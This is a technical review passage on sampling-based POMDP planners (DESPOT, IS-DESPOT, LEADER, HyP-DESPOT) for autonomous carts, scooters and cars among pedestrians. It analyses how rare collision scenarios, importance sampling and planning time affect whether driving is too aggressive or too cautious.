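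The cart takes three seconds to stop, and a person walking at 1.2 metres per second covers 3.6 metres in that time. Predicting where people will go is therefore useful even at this speed, because someone well to the side of the path can reach it before the cart stops. The limit of six pedestrians could also matter. If there is one person for every two square metres ahead of the cart, the six nearest are all within about 2.8 metres. The speed planner would ignore everyone further away, including people the cart could still stop for comfortably.

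Low speed made this much easier. At 3 metres per second, the cart would travel a metre in each planning cycle and need 9 metres to stop with a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared. MIT News reports that in another golf-cart trial in Singapore, the carts' relatively low speed gave the software more time to process sensor data and recalculate. Those carts could reach about 15 miles per hour, and at that speed the same deceleration would take 45 metres to stop a cart, well beyond the 30-metre range of the scanner used on the plaza.

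The emergency brake acted when a pedestrian came within 0.5 metres. The planner's ordinary braking can stop the cart in that distance only if the cart is moving at about 0.7 metres per second or less. To do so from top speed, the emergency brake would have to act immediately and slow the cart at 2.25 metres per second squared, 4.5 times the ordinary rate. Bai and colleagues don't report how strong this brake was or how often it acted.

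In the simulator, they count a near miss when the cart is within the same 0.5 metres of a pedestrian and moving too fast for ordinary braking to stop it in time. The real cart would then have depended on its emergency brake or on the pedestrian getting out of the way.

This makes the clean record on the plaza weak evidence for the planner. Bai and colleagues don't state the unit of the simulated risk, but the size of the error margins fits a fraction of trips with a near miss. If that is the unit, the reactive controller would have about a 38 per cent chance of completing 50 trips without a near miss, let alone a collision, and the planner would have about an 81 per cent chance. Counting near misses over several hundred trips could distinguish the two, but neither the paper nor the thesis reports how many trips the real cart made.

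## Sampling the rare events that cause collisions (2016 to 2022)

A planner that samples K scenarios can take account of a collision only if it happens in at least one of them. Suppose a pedestrian has probability p of stepping in front of the car. If the planner draws its scenarios independently, the chance that he does so in none of them is

(1 − p)ᴷ

For p = 0.01, this is 37 per cent with 100 scenarios and about 0.004 per cent with 1,000.

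### Why a small sample can favour speed

In the earlier pavement example, the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 5 for holding back. If the man crosses with probability 0.01, the expected penalty for accelerating is 10 points, so the car should hold back.

With K = 100, the planner estimates the 5-point penalty exactly, because it is the same in every scenario. Its estimate of the collision penalty depends on how many scenarios happen to include a crossing:

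- In 37 per cent of samples there is none. The estimated penalty is zero and the car accelerates.
- In another 37 per cent there is one, and the estimate is 10 points, which is correct.
- In the remaining 26 per cent there are two or more, and the estimate is at least 20 points.

These estimates are right on average, but the car acts on one sample at a time. An estimate that is too high doesn't change the decision, because the car was going to hold back anyway, but an estimate of zero makes it choose to accelerate. If the risk stays at 0.01 and the car draws a new sample three times a second, it has about a 75 per cent chance of wrongly choosing to accelerate at least once in a second.

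A small sample can also make the car too cautious. If the man crosses with probability 0.002, the expected penalty is only 2 points and the car should accelerate. But 18 per cent of samples include at least one crossing, which raises the estimate to 10 or more, and the car holds back unnecessarily. A small sample therefore makes the car too aggressive only when the collision penalty is large enough to make braking the right choice.

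More generally, let C be the collision penalty and G the gain from going faster. Braking is right when p is above G/C, but a sample is likely to include the event only when p is above roughly 1/K. If C is greater than K × G, the car should brake but often won't when p is between these two values. With K = 100 and G = 5, this happens when C exceeds 500. The range is 0.005 to 0.01 for a penalty of 1,000, and 0.0005 to 0.01 for a penalty of 10,000. With the reward values in Cai's thesis, where slowing down briefly loses about 35 points and a collision at 1 metre per second loses 1,000, a sample of 100 would produce a more even mix of the two errors.

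An estimate is still inaccurate if the event appears in the sample only once or twice. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) gives the relative error of an estimated collision probability as about 1/√(Kp), where K is the number of samples and p is the true probability. For p = 0.01 and K = 100, the typical error is as large as the probability itself. Reducing it to a tenth of the probability takes 10,000 samples. Estimates are less accurate further down a DESPOT tree, where the scenarios have split into smaller groups.

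Rare disasters cause another difficulty for POMCP-style searches. These searches give a bonus to seldom-tried actions, and the right size for that bonus depends on how widely the rewards vary. Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events*, tested a rule with such a bonus on repeated choices between two actions. One action usually lost about 30 points and the other about 70, but each had a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000. With a bonus tuned for the same problem without the disasters, the rule chose the better action only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. One of their remedies, called splitting, makes several copies of a simulation whenever it gets close to the disaster, continues each separately and averages the results.

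### Drawing dangerous scenarios more often

Importance sampling is an older statistical technique for the same problem. The planner draws scenarios from a different distribution, q, in which dangerous events are more common. It then multiplies each result by p/q, the scenario's real probability divided by its probability under q. This weight corrects for the oversampling, so the estimate is still right on average.

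In the pavement example, q could give the man a 0.5 probability of crossing. A scenario with a crossing then has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and one without has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. A sample of 100 scenarios contains about 50 crossings, so the estimated penalty is about 50 × 0.02 × 1,000/100, or 10 points, which is the true value. The typical error falls from about 10 points to about 1, and the sample almost certainly includes a crossing.

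Luo and colleagues built this technique into DESPOT in 2016 and called the result IS-DESPOT. It can change the probabilities of the starting state, which includes the pedestrians' goals, and of every later movement and observation. The weight of a scenario is the product of the ratios p/q for all the events in it so far. The estimated value of a policy π becomes

V̂_π(b) = (1/K) Σ_ζ Σₜ w(ζ₀:ₜ) γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ₊₁)

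Here ζ is one simulated future, aₜ₊₁ is the action taken in state sₜ, and w(ζ₀:ₜ) is the weight of that future up to time t. The rest of the algorithm is the same as in DESPOT.

A second version normalises the weights, dividing by their sum instead of by K. Suppose the sample of 100 contains 40 crossings instead of 50. The weights then add up to 119.6, and a reward of 5 points that occurs in every scenario is estimated as 5.98. Dividing by 119.6 instead of 100 gives the correct value of 5. Normalising introduces a small bias, which disappears as the sample grows, but it often makes the estimates steadier.

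Luo and colleagues prove that DESPOT's performance guarantee still holds, with the error term multiplied by the largest possible weight. That weight is at least 1, so the new bound is never tighter than the original and can be far looser. If q makes an ordinary step 10 per cent less likely than it really is, the weight of 90 such steps is (1/0.9)⁹⁰, or about 13,000. The guarantee therefore gives no reason to expect better driving. The reasons to use importance sampling are the smaller error that a well-chosen q produces and the experimental results.

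### Choosing what to oversample

A poor choice of q can make the estimates worse than ordinary sampling would. For a single policy π, Luo and colleagues prove that the best distribution for sampling states is

q*(s) ∝ b(s) · √( E(v | s, π)² + Var(v | s, π) )

where v is the total discounted reward from state s onwards. The belief b(s) is how likely the state is, and the square root measures how large the reward or penalty from it tends to be. The variance is there because the planner simulates what follows from each state instead of calculating it exactly. A state from which most futures are harmless and a few end in a collision has a high variance, so it needs many samples even if its average value is unremarkable.

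The planner compares many policies, and each has its own best sampling distribution. Luo and colleagues show that a distribution designed for one policy works fairly well for others whose rewards have similar means and variances. They therefore run plain DESPOT many times in simulation before the real task and record the total reward that followed each state. They group the states by a few features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and calculate the mean and variance for each group. They used 50,000 simulations for their benchmark tasks. Luo and colleagues list the need for a realistic simulator among the method's limitations. The planner can't learn to sample a kind of accident that never occurs in the simulator.

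Their simplest test is a game with two doors and a tiger behind one of them. The player gets 10 points for opening the door without the tiger. The player loses 1 point for listening, which correctly identifies the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time. In this version, the tiger is behind the left door with probability 0.99. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points if it is the left door and 10,000 if it is the right.

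If the rare case is left out, opening the right door at once looks like a certain gain of 10 points. Its true expected value is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10,000, or about −90. After the player hears the tiger on the left once, the chance that it is on the right falls to about 0.0018, but the expected value of opening that door is still about −8. If the player hears it on the left twice, the value rises to about +7.

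When the tiger is on the left, the total reward has a learned mean of 4.36 and variance of 7.34, so the square root in the formula is about 5.1. When it is on the right, the mean is −65.84 and the variance about 567,000, so the square root is about 756. Multiplying these square roots by the probabilities of left and right, 0.99 and 0.01, gives roughly 5.1 and 7.6. IS-DESPOT therefore samples the tiger on the right 60 per cent of the time, although it is there only 1 per cent of the time.

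With 32 scenarios, both versions of IS-DESPOT performed almost as well as the best possible policy, which Luo and colleagues computed with SARSOP. Plain DESPOT didn't reach that level even with 500. At the start of the game, a sample of 500 nearly always includes scenarios with the tiger on the right. But after the player has heard the tiger on the left once, a new sample of 500 has no such scenarios about 41 per cent of the time, although opening the right-hand door is still a mistake. If IS-DESPOT applies the same learned figures to the new belief, a sample of 32 has none less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

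The same comparison on four other tasks shows where the technique helps. Scores are average total rewards with one second of planning per move.

| Task | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT | IS-DESPOT, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger with a rare large penalty | −2.20 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Aircraft avoiding an obstacle | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.44 |
| Finding landmines | −11.09 | −3.45 | −3.69 |
| Rock Sample | 18.37 | 18.30 | 18.68 |
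| Pocman | 317.90 | 315.13 | 326.92 |

The gain is clearest for the tiger and the landmines, where one rare mistake loses 10,000 or 1,000 points. Rock Sample has no rare disasters, and its small differences are within the margins of error. In Pocman, only the normalised version scored higher than DESPOT. Luo and colleagues also tried a hand-made distribution that made the ghosts chase the player more often at every distance. With normalised weights it scored 317, no better than natural sampling. The learned distribution also increased the chasing, but the increase depended on the ghost's distance from the player.

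### Three causes of near-collisions

The 2016 paper had no driving experiments. In the later journal version, Luo and colleagues tested IS-DESPOT on a single-seater electric scooter on the same university plaza as the golf cart. The scooter divided path planning from speed planning in the same way. Its top speed was 1.2 metres per second, and K was 100.

They began by looking at near-collisions that had occurred with plain DESPOT, and found three main causes. In each case, the planner had failed to sample a particular kind of event:

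- A pedestrian suddenly changes goal.
- The "decelerate" action fails several times in a row. In the planner's model, each attempt to change speed has a small chance of doing nothing.
- A pedestrian walks straight into the vehicle, for example while looking at a phone.

The second cause is a sequence of events, and such sequences quickly become too rare to sample as they get longer. If braking failed 10 per cent of the time (an invented figure), three failures in a row would have a probability of 0.001, and a sample of 100 would include no such sequence about 90 per cent of the time.

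Luo and colleagues hand-wrote a distribution that made all three events more common, because it was too difficult to collect enough driving data on the real vehicle to learn one.

In a scene staged to compare the planners on the plaza, a pedestrian could be heading for a place called Cheers, heading for a garage, or standing still. He walked towards Cheers for several steps, then turned abruptly towards the garage. Until then, the belief that he was going to the garage was very low, so DESPOT had almost no scenarios in which he went there, and the scooter had accelerated. After he turned, the belief changed quickly and the planner chose to brake, but the scooter was going too fast and its emergency stop took over.

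With IS-DESPOT, the scooter kept its speed where it had previously accelerated. When the man turned, it slowed over two steps, let him pass and continued to its goal. The belief that he was going to the garage was low in this run too, but many more of the scenarios had him going there.

This resembles the pavement accident, where the car acted only on the most likely goal. The scooter's planner was designed to consider every goal, but a goal with almost no scenarios has almost no influence on its decision. Limiting the sample therefore brought back much of the mistake that POMDP planning was meant to prevent.

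Importance sampling helps when the model gives a dangerous event a reasonable probability but the sample happens to leave it out. It doesn't correct the model's probabilities. If the model gives a pedestrian a one-in-a-million chance of jumping in front of the vehicle at each step, IS-DESPOT can include the jump in half of its scenarios, but the weights will reduce its influence to one in a million again. Better sampling would therefore not have helped Cai's golf cart with the people who jumped in front of it.

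### Why a larger penalty barely helped

The staged scene shows the mechanism, but a single pair of runs can't show how often it matters. Luo and colleagues therefore ran 15,000 simulated trials of each planner in a similar situation, in which the scooter drives 10 metres straight through a 7-by-17-metre area among six pedestrians with random positions and goals. IS-DESPOT's collision rate was just over a quarter of DESPOT's, but both rates were below 0.001, so the comparison is probably based on few collisions. Travel time and total acceleration were about the same for both planners.

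They also varied the collision penalty, and the collision rate fell very little as they raised it. The penalty is supposed to set how much risk the planner accepts, so an engineer whose car drives too fast might try raising it first.

The pavement example shows why. With K = 100 and a gain of 5 points, each scenario with a collision adds C/100 points to the estimated penalty for accelerating, so one is enough to make the car hold back once C is above 500. If no scenario has a collision, the estimated penalty is zero whatever the value of C, so the car accelerates. Doubling the penalty from 1,000 to 2,000 therefore does not change the decision in either case, and the car still accelerates in 37 per cent of samples. In real driving the gain from speed varies from moment to moment, so a higher penalty could still have a slight effect.

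IS-DESPOT avoided most of the remaining collisions with the same vehicle and in about the same travel time, so the penalty's weak effect wasn't mainly because people walked into the scooter when it had no time to stop. Together, the two results are good evidence that DESPOT was driving over-aggressively in the sense used here. Both planners had the same model and reward, and the one with better samples hit fewer people. The similar travel times suggest that it didn't achieve this by being more cautious all the time.

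Luo and colleagues designed the sampling distribution after studying this vehicle's near-collisions. The experiment therefore shows how much a planner can gain when its designers already know which events it is missing, but it provides less evidence about accidents that nobody has thought of.

*Interactive Planning for Autonomous Urban Driving in Adversarial Scenarios* (Luo, Meghjani and colleagues, 2021) used IS-DESPOT for a car among other cars. A neural network estimates whether each driver is normal or erratic in steering, speed or both, and the planner oversamples collisions with the erratic ones. In one simulated scene, a slow car swerved within its lane and often changed lanes. A version of the planner that assumed all drivers were rational mistook the swerving for an ordinary lane change, tried to overtake and crashed, while the full planner slowed down and kept its distance. In another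 scene, a car braked and changed speed at random. A version that assumed every driver was dangerous stayed safe but took longer to arrive, while the full planner changed lanes, waited for a safe gap and overtook. These versions differ in what they assume about other drivers as well as in what they sample, so the scenes don't isolate the effect of importance sampling.

### Learning what to oversample

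Writing a sampling distribution by hand is manageable for six pedestrians and three known causes of trouble, but in heavy traffic the dangerous behaviour changes from moment to moment. In *LEADER*, Danesh, Cai and Hsu (2022) trained a neural network to choose what to oversample at each planning step.

The network, called the attention generator, receives the current belief and observation. For each of the 20 nearest road users, it outputs a sampling probability for every route that road user might take. A planner based on IS-DESPOT then draws its scenarios with these probabilities and searches for the best acceleration. Unlike the general form of IS-DESPOT, LEADER changes only the sampling of the starting state, which contains the intended routes. Each scenario's weight is therefore p(s₀)/q(s₀) and doesn't grow with the length of the simulation.

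The weight can still become very large when there are many road users. The model treats their intentions as independent, so with 20 road users the weight is a product of 20 ratios. If the generator halved the probability of each road user's likeliest route, a scenario in which all 20 took that route would have a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. A few such scenarios could dominate the estimate, so the generator has to exaggerate the behaviour of only some road users.

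Nobody labels the dangerous routes for the generator. Danesh and colleagues train it through a minimax game:

min over q, max over π, of V̂_π(b, z | q)

The planner searches for the policy π with the highest estimated value, and the generator searches for the sampling distribution q that minimises that value. Routes that lead to collisions lower the value, so the generator should learn to emphasise them. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the planner's estimate from the belief, the observation and q. Training the generator requires the critic because the critic's output is differentiable with respect to q, unlike the result of a tree search.

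The generator can make a difference in this game only because the sample is small. With unlimited samples, the weights would cancel the effect of q, and every reasonable q would give the same value. The policy that looks best on a small sample tends to be worse than it looks, often because the sample lacks the futures in which it goes wrong. Adding those futures brings the estimate down towards the true value. This would explain how a generator that always searches for the worst futures can produce a planner that isn't simply more cautious.

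In one example from Danesh and colleagues, another car is driving alongside on a highway. It is nearer to the lane on its right, so it is more likely to merge right, but a merge to the left would bring it into the planner's path. The generator gives more attention to the left merge, and the planner slows down.

LEADER was trained and tested in SUMMIT, a simulator of dense mixed traffic, on maps of three real places: a highway in Singapore, the Magic Roundabout in Swindon and Meskel Square in Addis Ababa. With 12 planners collecting experience in parallel, LEADER outperformed the best of the other planners after about 19 hours of training. The final test had 400 runs, with routes and starting positions not used in training.

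| Method | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| LEADER | 0.007 | 115 |
| DESPOT, uniform attention | 0.014 | 102 |
| DESPOT, attention by time to collision | 0.016 | 100 |
| SMBPO | 0.038 | 47 |
| ESAC | 0.050 | 19 |

SMBPO and ESAC are reinforcement-learning methods, which learn a driving policy by trial and error. LEADER had half the collision rate of the better DESPOT version and travelled 13 per cent farther. It also had the best smoothness score, which is based on how rarely the car decelerates. If the stated unit is right, though, 400 runs would contain hardly any collisions unless each run was very long.

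"Uniform attention" gives all of a road user's possible routes equal attention, however unlikely some of them are, so it already oversamples rare behaviour. The comparison is therefore evidence that learning what to oversample works better than treating all routes alike. It doesn't measure what LEADER gains over natural sampling, because none of the methods in the table samples routes from the belief, as ordinary DESPOT does.

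The version based on time to collision gives more attention to a route the sooner it would lead to a collision, yet it did no better than uniform attention on any of the measures. This shows again that a sensible rule can be a poor sampling distribution. A distribution that puts too many samples on unlikely routes can also cause needless braking, because it makes the estimates for ordinary traffic less reliable. That may be why LEADER drove both further and more safely.

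This evidence is indirect for pedestrians with hidden goals. The road users in LEADER's tests follow routes through a network of lanes, whereas a person on a plaza can turn in any direction. The planner also predicts traffic with GAMMA, the motion model that the simulator uses to move the traffic. Danesh and colleagues argue that attending to the worst cases should make LEADER less sensitive to model errors than other planners, but a test in which the model is largely right can't show this.

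### Later successors

*BoT-Drive* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) moved importance sampling to a later stage of planning. Its planner first runs a DESPOT search over whole manoeuvres, such as following a lane or changing lanes to the left. It then draws new scenarios that emphasise important events, generates a candidate trajectory for each, and tests every candidate in all the scenarios. The car follows the trajectory with the highest weighted average value.

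They tested this step directly on 100 traffic scenes recorded in Shanghai, each 40 seconds long. The collision rate was 1 per cent when they drew scenarios from the ordinary belief and zero when they used importance sampling. The time to reach the goal was almost the same, at 41.39 and 41.44 seconds respectively. The direction agrees with the scooter experiment, though a difference of one percentage point on 100 scenes is small.

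The same planner also had fewer collisions than the learning-based methods it was compared with on nuPlan, a large benchmark built from recorded driving. It collided in 0.81 per cent of 1,118 regular scenes, or about nine, all with pedestrians who did not react to the car. In 272 harder scenes the rate was 4.41 per cent, or 1.47 per cent excluding collisions with such pedestrians. The planner models only lane following and lane changing. Pedestrians do neither, and oversampling cannot add movements that the model doesn't contain.

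Other recent work changes the objective instead of the sampling. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so a planner that uses it gives bad outcomes more weight. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) applies CVaR repeatedly through the search tree and adapts three existing planning algorithms to it. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies CVaR only to the cost of each step, so existing planners can use it without any other change.

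Both methods estimate the measure from samples, so collisions missing from the samples remain a problem. Suppose α is 0.05 and the planner has 100 equally weighted scenarios, so CVaR averages the worst five. If one scenario contains a collision with a penalty of 1,000 and the rest have no penalty, CVaR is 200 and the ordinary average is 10. If no scenario contains a collision, both are zero.

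## What a tenth of a second of planning does to driving (2018)

A planner could catch most rare events by sampling many thousands of scenarios, but it has to simulate them all before the car must act. HyP-DESPOT, which Cai and colleagues presented in June 2018 and extended in a 2021 journal version, does more of this simulation in the available time by running DESPOT in parallel on a CPU and a GPU. Their driving test compares planners that each have 0.1 seconds per decision but complete very different amounts of search.

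### What fits into 0.1 seconds

To expand a node, DESPOT simulates each action, followed by the default policy, in every scenario at the node. The root takes the most computation because it holds all K scenarios. With three actions, 100 scenarios and simulations of 90 steps, the golf cart's planning horizon, expanding the root would take 27,000 simulated steps. If each step moves a car and 20 pedestrians, the planner would have to compute 567,000 movements.

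With K = 1,000, there are 5.67 million movements to simulate. A single 2.6 GHz CPU core could use only about 46 clock cycles on each to finish in 0.1 seconds, and it would have looked just one action ahead. Simulations that end early reduce the work, but Cai and colleagues report that DESPOT could not handle more than 100 scenarios in 0.1 seconds on their driving task.

A time limit therefore forces a choice between many scenarios and a deep search. Cai and colleagues measured this trade-off on a different task, in which a robot crosses a 13-by-13 map with mostly unknown obstacles. With one second per move, DESPOT's score fell as they raised the number of scenarios, K, from 100 to 5,000. HyP-DESPOT's score rose, although its search became shallower.

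If the planner samples too few scenarios, it may overlook a rare collision and accelerate the car. When its search is too shallow, most of the estimated value comes from the default policy, so the car tends to share that policy's faults, which may be timidity or recklessness.

### Dividing the work between two processors

HyP-DESPOT runs the tree search on several CPU threads and the scenario simulations on the GPU. The search is irregular work, because each path depends on the results of earlier paths. The simulations repeat the same calculation from different starting states, and none depends on another. This suits the GPU, which can run thousands of similar calculations at once.

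Several CPU threads are no help if they all do the same thing. DESPOT's rule for choosing a path involves no randomness, so two threads that start together would take the same one. HyP-DESPOT therefore adds a bonus to each action's upper bound u(b, a):

u⁺(b, a) = u(b, a) + c √( log(|Φ_b| N(b)) / (|Φ_b| N(b, a)) )

Here |Φ_b| is the number of scenarios at node b, N(b) is the number of visits to the node, N(b, a) is the number of visits to action a at that node, and c sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus shrinks as soon as a thread picks the action, so the next thread is more likely to try another. For observations, HyP-DESPOT temporarily lowers the score of any branch that a thread is exploring and restores it when the thread leaves. On the map task, adding CPU threads without the bonus or the temporary score reduction gave no speed-up over using the GPU alone.

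Exploring this way can divert the search from its most promising branches. In the journal version, Cai and colleagues make some passes through the tree follow DESPOT's original rule. They prove that the search then finishes in finite time with a near-optimal policy for the sampled tree. The proof doesn't establish how much of the search will finish in 0.1 seconds.

When a thread reaches the edge of the tree, the GPU takes over. It handles several nodes at once, running all the actions and scenarios for each node in parallel. Within each simulated step, it also moves the car and the pedestrians in parallel. Reading from the GPU's main memory takes 400 to 800 clock cycles, compared with about 15 for a CPU, so it needs enough calculations under way that some can proceed while others wait for data.

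### Why a crowd limits the speed-up

Cai and colleagues measure speed-up by comparing how many nodes each planner adds to its tree in the same planning time. In their third task, two robots collect rocks, with 625 possible joint actions.

| Task | HyP-DESPOT, 2018 | GPU only, 2021 | HyP-DESPOT, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an unknown map | 344 | 143 | 416 |
| Two robots collecting rocks | 297 | 119 | 403 |
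| Driving in a crowd | 15 | 23 | 31 |

Driving gains far less because it has far more possible observations. The robot on the map senses whether each of the eight squares around it is occupied, so it can make at most 256 observations, and many scenarios still share nodes as the search goes deeper. A car tracking 20 pedestrians has more than 10¹¹² possible observations, so after a step or two almost every scenario has its own node.

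At the root, with three actions, 1,000 scenarios and 21 moving bodies, the GPU can calculate 63,000 movements at once. A node with one scenario has only 63, and passing the data back and forth takes more time than calculating them in parallel saves. The journal version returns such nodes to the CPU, which raised the driving speed-up by 62 per cent, so a large part of the driving search must take place in single-scenario nodes.

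This splitting also leads to overfitting. *DESPOT-α* (Garg, Hsu and Lee, 2019) shows this with a robot that chases an opponent across a grid. The diagonal route passes squares with a penalty of 100, and the robot veers off its intended direction 30 per cent of the time. DESPOT often took that route anyway, because it planned for each scenario as if the timing of the veers were known in advance. In a crowd, raising the number of scenarios, K, from 100 to 1,000 won't prevent this, because with 10¹¹² possible observations 1,000 scenarios separate almost as quickly as 100. The larger sample mainly improves the choice of the first action.

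### The driving test

In the 2018 simulation, a car follows a planned path through a dense crowd and tries to reach its goal within 200 time steps. It considers the 20 nearest pedestrians and chooses an action ten times a second. Attempts to accelerate or decelerate fail 1 per cent of the time. The three speed actions, the straight-line walking model and the rewards follow Bai and colleagues.

GPU-DESPOT in the table uses the GPU for simulations but not the parallel CPU search.

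| Planner | K | Collision rate | Distance | Decelerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESPOT | 100 | 0.00177 ± 0.0002 | 12.49 ± 0.1 | 8.18 ± 0.07 |
| GPU-DESPOT | 1,000 | 0.000496 ± 0.00008 | 9.13 ± 0.07 | 6.74 ± 0.05 |
| HyP-DESPOT | 1,000 | 0.000612 ± 0.00008 | 10.03 ± 0.08 | 6.05 ± 0.05 |

Plain DESPOT, which searched the least of the three planners, travelled furthest, had the most collisions and braked most often. It travelled 25 per cent further than HyP-DESPOT and had 2.9 times the collision rate, which led Cai and colleagues to call its driving over-aggressive. All three planners used the same reward function, and HyP-DESPOT earned more total reward than DESPOT, so by that measure DESPOT's extra distance did not make up for its collisions.

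The braking figures are weaker evidence because a car that travels further has more occasions to brake. Per unit of distance, DESPOT decelerated 0.65 times, HyP-DESPOT 0.60 times and GPU-DESPOT 0.74 times.

Neither version of the paper gives the unit of the collision rate. Garg and colleagues, from the same university, use collisions per metre for a nearly identical task. If that is the unit here, and the distances are in metres, DESPOT had about 2.2 collisions per 100 trials and HyP-DESPOT about 0.6. If the rate is per time step and trials last the full 200 steps, the figures are about 35 and 12. DESPOT collided more often either way, but it is unclear how often.

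### Too few scenarios or too little depth

DESPOT and HyP-DESPOT differ in the number of scenarios, the size of the tree and the hardware, so the table can't show directly which of these made the driving safer, though other figures give some clues.

HyP-DESPOT built about 15 times as many nodes as DESPOT. If Cai and colleagues measured this with the values of K in the table, HyP-DESPOT also used ten times as many scenarios, so it built only about 1.5 times as many nodes per scenario. Since scenarios in a crowd soon occupy separate nodes, most of the extra nodes probably widened the tree rather than deepening it. This suggests that the larger sample of scenarios explains the lower collision rate.

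GPU-DESPOT and HyP-DESPOT allow a cleaner comparison because both used the same K, planning time and GPU. HyP-DESPOT searched more of the tree, and its car went 10 per cent further and braked 10 per cent less. The difference between their collision rates is about as large as its margin of error. Here more search appears to have made the car drive more aggressively, so GPU-DESPOT was probably somewhat too cautious. Its shallower search would have relied more on the default policy. If that policy brakes whenever someone is near, the planner undervalues a plan that slows slightly and then passes.

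In this experiment, using too few scenarios seems to have made the car too fast, while searching too little among a fixed number of scenarios seems to have made it too slow. The claim that too little planning time makes a car aggressive is therefore too simple.

The later test by Garg and colleagues also suggests that the sample matters, but the link with speed is less clear. Their car considered 12 pedestrians, each heading in one of two directions, and again had 0.1 seconds per decision. DESPOT with K = 200 had 0.0014 collisions per metre and travelled 12.2 metres, while HyP-DESPOT with K = 1,000 had 0.0004 collisions per metre and travelled 11.9 metres. DESPOT's collision rate was more than three times as high, but it travelled only about 2 per cent farther. Most of its extra collisions must have come from driving too fast at the wrong moments rather than from a higher overall speed, which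 matches the scooter experiment with importance sampling.

Garg and colleagues also explain why DESPOT did best with 200 scenarios, even though it could then make few passes through the tree. It mostly followed its default policy, which they describe as very good. If the same was true in 2018, some of what looks like over-aggressive planning may have been the default policy's driving. Results for the default policy alone would have settled this, but Cai and colleagues didn't report them.

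### The journal version reverses the result

For the 2021 version, Cai and colleagues repeated the driving test with different pedestrians. About 30 per cent were attentive and cooperated to avoid collisions, while the rest were distracted and walked straight to their goals. The planners used the same values of K and the same 0.1 seconds of planning time.

| Planner | K | Collision rate | Efficiency | Decelerations |
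|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESPOT | 100 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0144 | 12.7 ± 0.03 |
| GPU-DESPOT | 1,000 | 0.00024 ± 0.00005 | 1.848 | 12.6 ± 0.05 |
| HyP-DESPOT | 1,000 | 0.00010 ± 0.00003 | 1.812 | 12.7 ± 0.04 |

Efficiency is the time limit divided by the time the car took, or zero if the car doesn't arrive. Every successful trip scores at least 1, because the car can't take longer than the limit, so an average of 0.0144 means DESPOT reached the goal in at most 1.4 per cent of trials. It had no collisions because it made so little progress. It still braked as often as the others, so it was probably starting and stopping repeatedly.

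In the journal paper, the algorithm that was too aggressive in 2018 was far too conservative, with the same K and planning time. The paper does not explain the reversal. It omits the earlier remark about over-aggressive driving and instead credits HyP-DESPOT with better efficiency.

A likely cause is that DESPOT completed so little search that it mostly followed a cautious default policy, which left the car stuck in the crowd. Missing rare collisions can't be the main cause this time, since that would make a car accelerate. The attentive pedestrians may also have slowed the search if the planner simulated their more complicated behaviour, but the paper doesn't say whether it did. A change in the default policy or the density of the crowd could have had the same effect.

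In both versions, HyP-DESPOT did better than GPU-DESPOT with the same number of scenarios. In the 2018 version, it travelled further with no clear change in collisions. In the 2021 version, its collision rate was less than half of GPU-DESPOT's, a difference of about 2.3 standard errors, and its efficiency was nearly the same. More search improved the driving both times, but the crowd and the planner's other settings determined whether the car became faster or safer.

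### Varying only the planning time

Neither version varies the planning time on the driving task. Cai and colleagues varied it on the map task, where they gave DESPOT between 1 and 10 seconds per move and HyP-DESPOT a quarter of a second. DESPOT needed more than 40 times as long as HyP-DESPOT to perform comparably, and it was improving slowly by 10 seconds.

That experiment shows the value of faster search but reveals little about aggression. Hitting an obstacle on the map loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 20, so the task has no rare, large penalty that a small sample could miss. By contrast, a collision loses 1,000 points in the driving task of Garg and colleagues.

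Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) came closest to a test on driving in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* They used DESPOT to control a car's speed among simulated pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and compared eight methods of predicting how the others would move. The simulation advanced in steps of 0.03 seconds, and they ran it with each step taking a thirtieth of a second, a third of a second or a full second of real time. The slower settings gave the planner more computing time for the same amount of simulated movement.

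They scored the driving from 0 to 1 by averaging measures of safety, speed and comfort. All eight methods scored higher with a third of a second to plan than with a thirtieth. When the planner assumed that everyone kept a constant velocity, a prediction that takes a thousandth of a second, the score rose only from 0.753 to 0.771, then slipped to 0.761 with a full second. With a neural network that takes ten times as long to make a prediction, the three scores were 0.644, 0.753 and 0.766. Extra time helped most when each prediction was slow, as one would expect if the planner had previously been unable to search enough.

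These results come from 50 driving scenarios per method. The published scores for the three speeds combine all the measures, so an improvement could come from a reckless car slowing down or a timid one speeding up. The safety measure also counts any approach within 1 metre, because Tran and colleagues found that DESPOT rarely caused collisions.

A direct test would keep the pedestrians, reward, default policy and computer the same, and pause the simulator while the planner works. Without the pause, a longer search would also mean acting on older information. The test would then vary the planning time, say from 0.1 to 10 seconds, separately for K = 100 and K = 1,000, with the default policy alone as a further comparison. The possible outcomes would mean different things:

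- If the collision rate falls when K rises but hardly changes with more time, the planner was missing dangerous events in its sample.
- If extra time at K = 100 removes most of the collisions, the search was too shallow.
- If DESPOT with 0.1 seconds drives much like its default policy, the aggression or caution belongs mainly to that policy.

Going by the 15-fold speed-up, plain DESPOT would need roughly 1.5 seconds per decision to build a tree as large as HyP-DESPOT's in the 2018 test. A trial of 200 steps would take about five minutes, so thousands of trials would be manageable on several machines. The code that Cai and colleagues released can save and reload a set of scenarios, so an experimenter could search the same sample for different lengths of time. But its two examples are the map and rock tasks, so the experimenter would have to rebuild the driving model.

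The real vehicle in the HyP-DESPOT papers drove on a campus plaza at up to 1 metre per second, and its laptop had 0.3 seconds to make each decision. It handled 20 pedestrians at a time, compared with six for the golf cart. In one encounter it slowed for someone cutting across its path, and in another it steered into free space to pass an oncoming pedestrian without slowing. Cai and colleagues describe the driving as safe and smooth, but they report no collision or near-miss rates and no runs with a shorter planning time.

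## Cars that stop too much, and pedestrians who give way (2018 to 2026)

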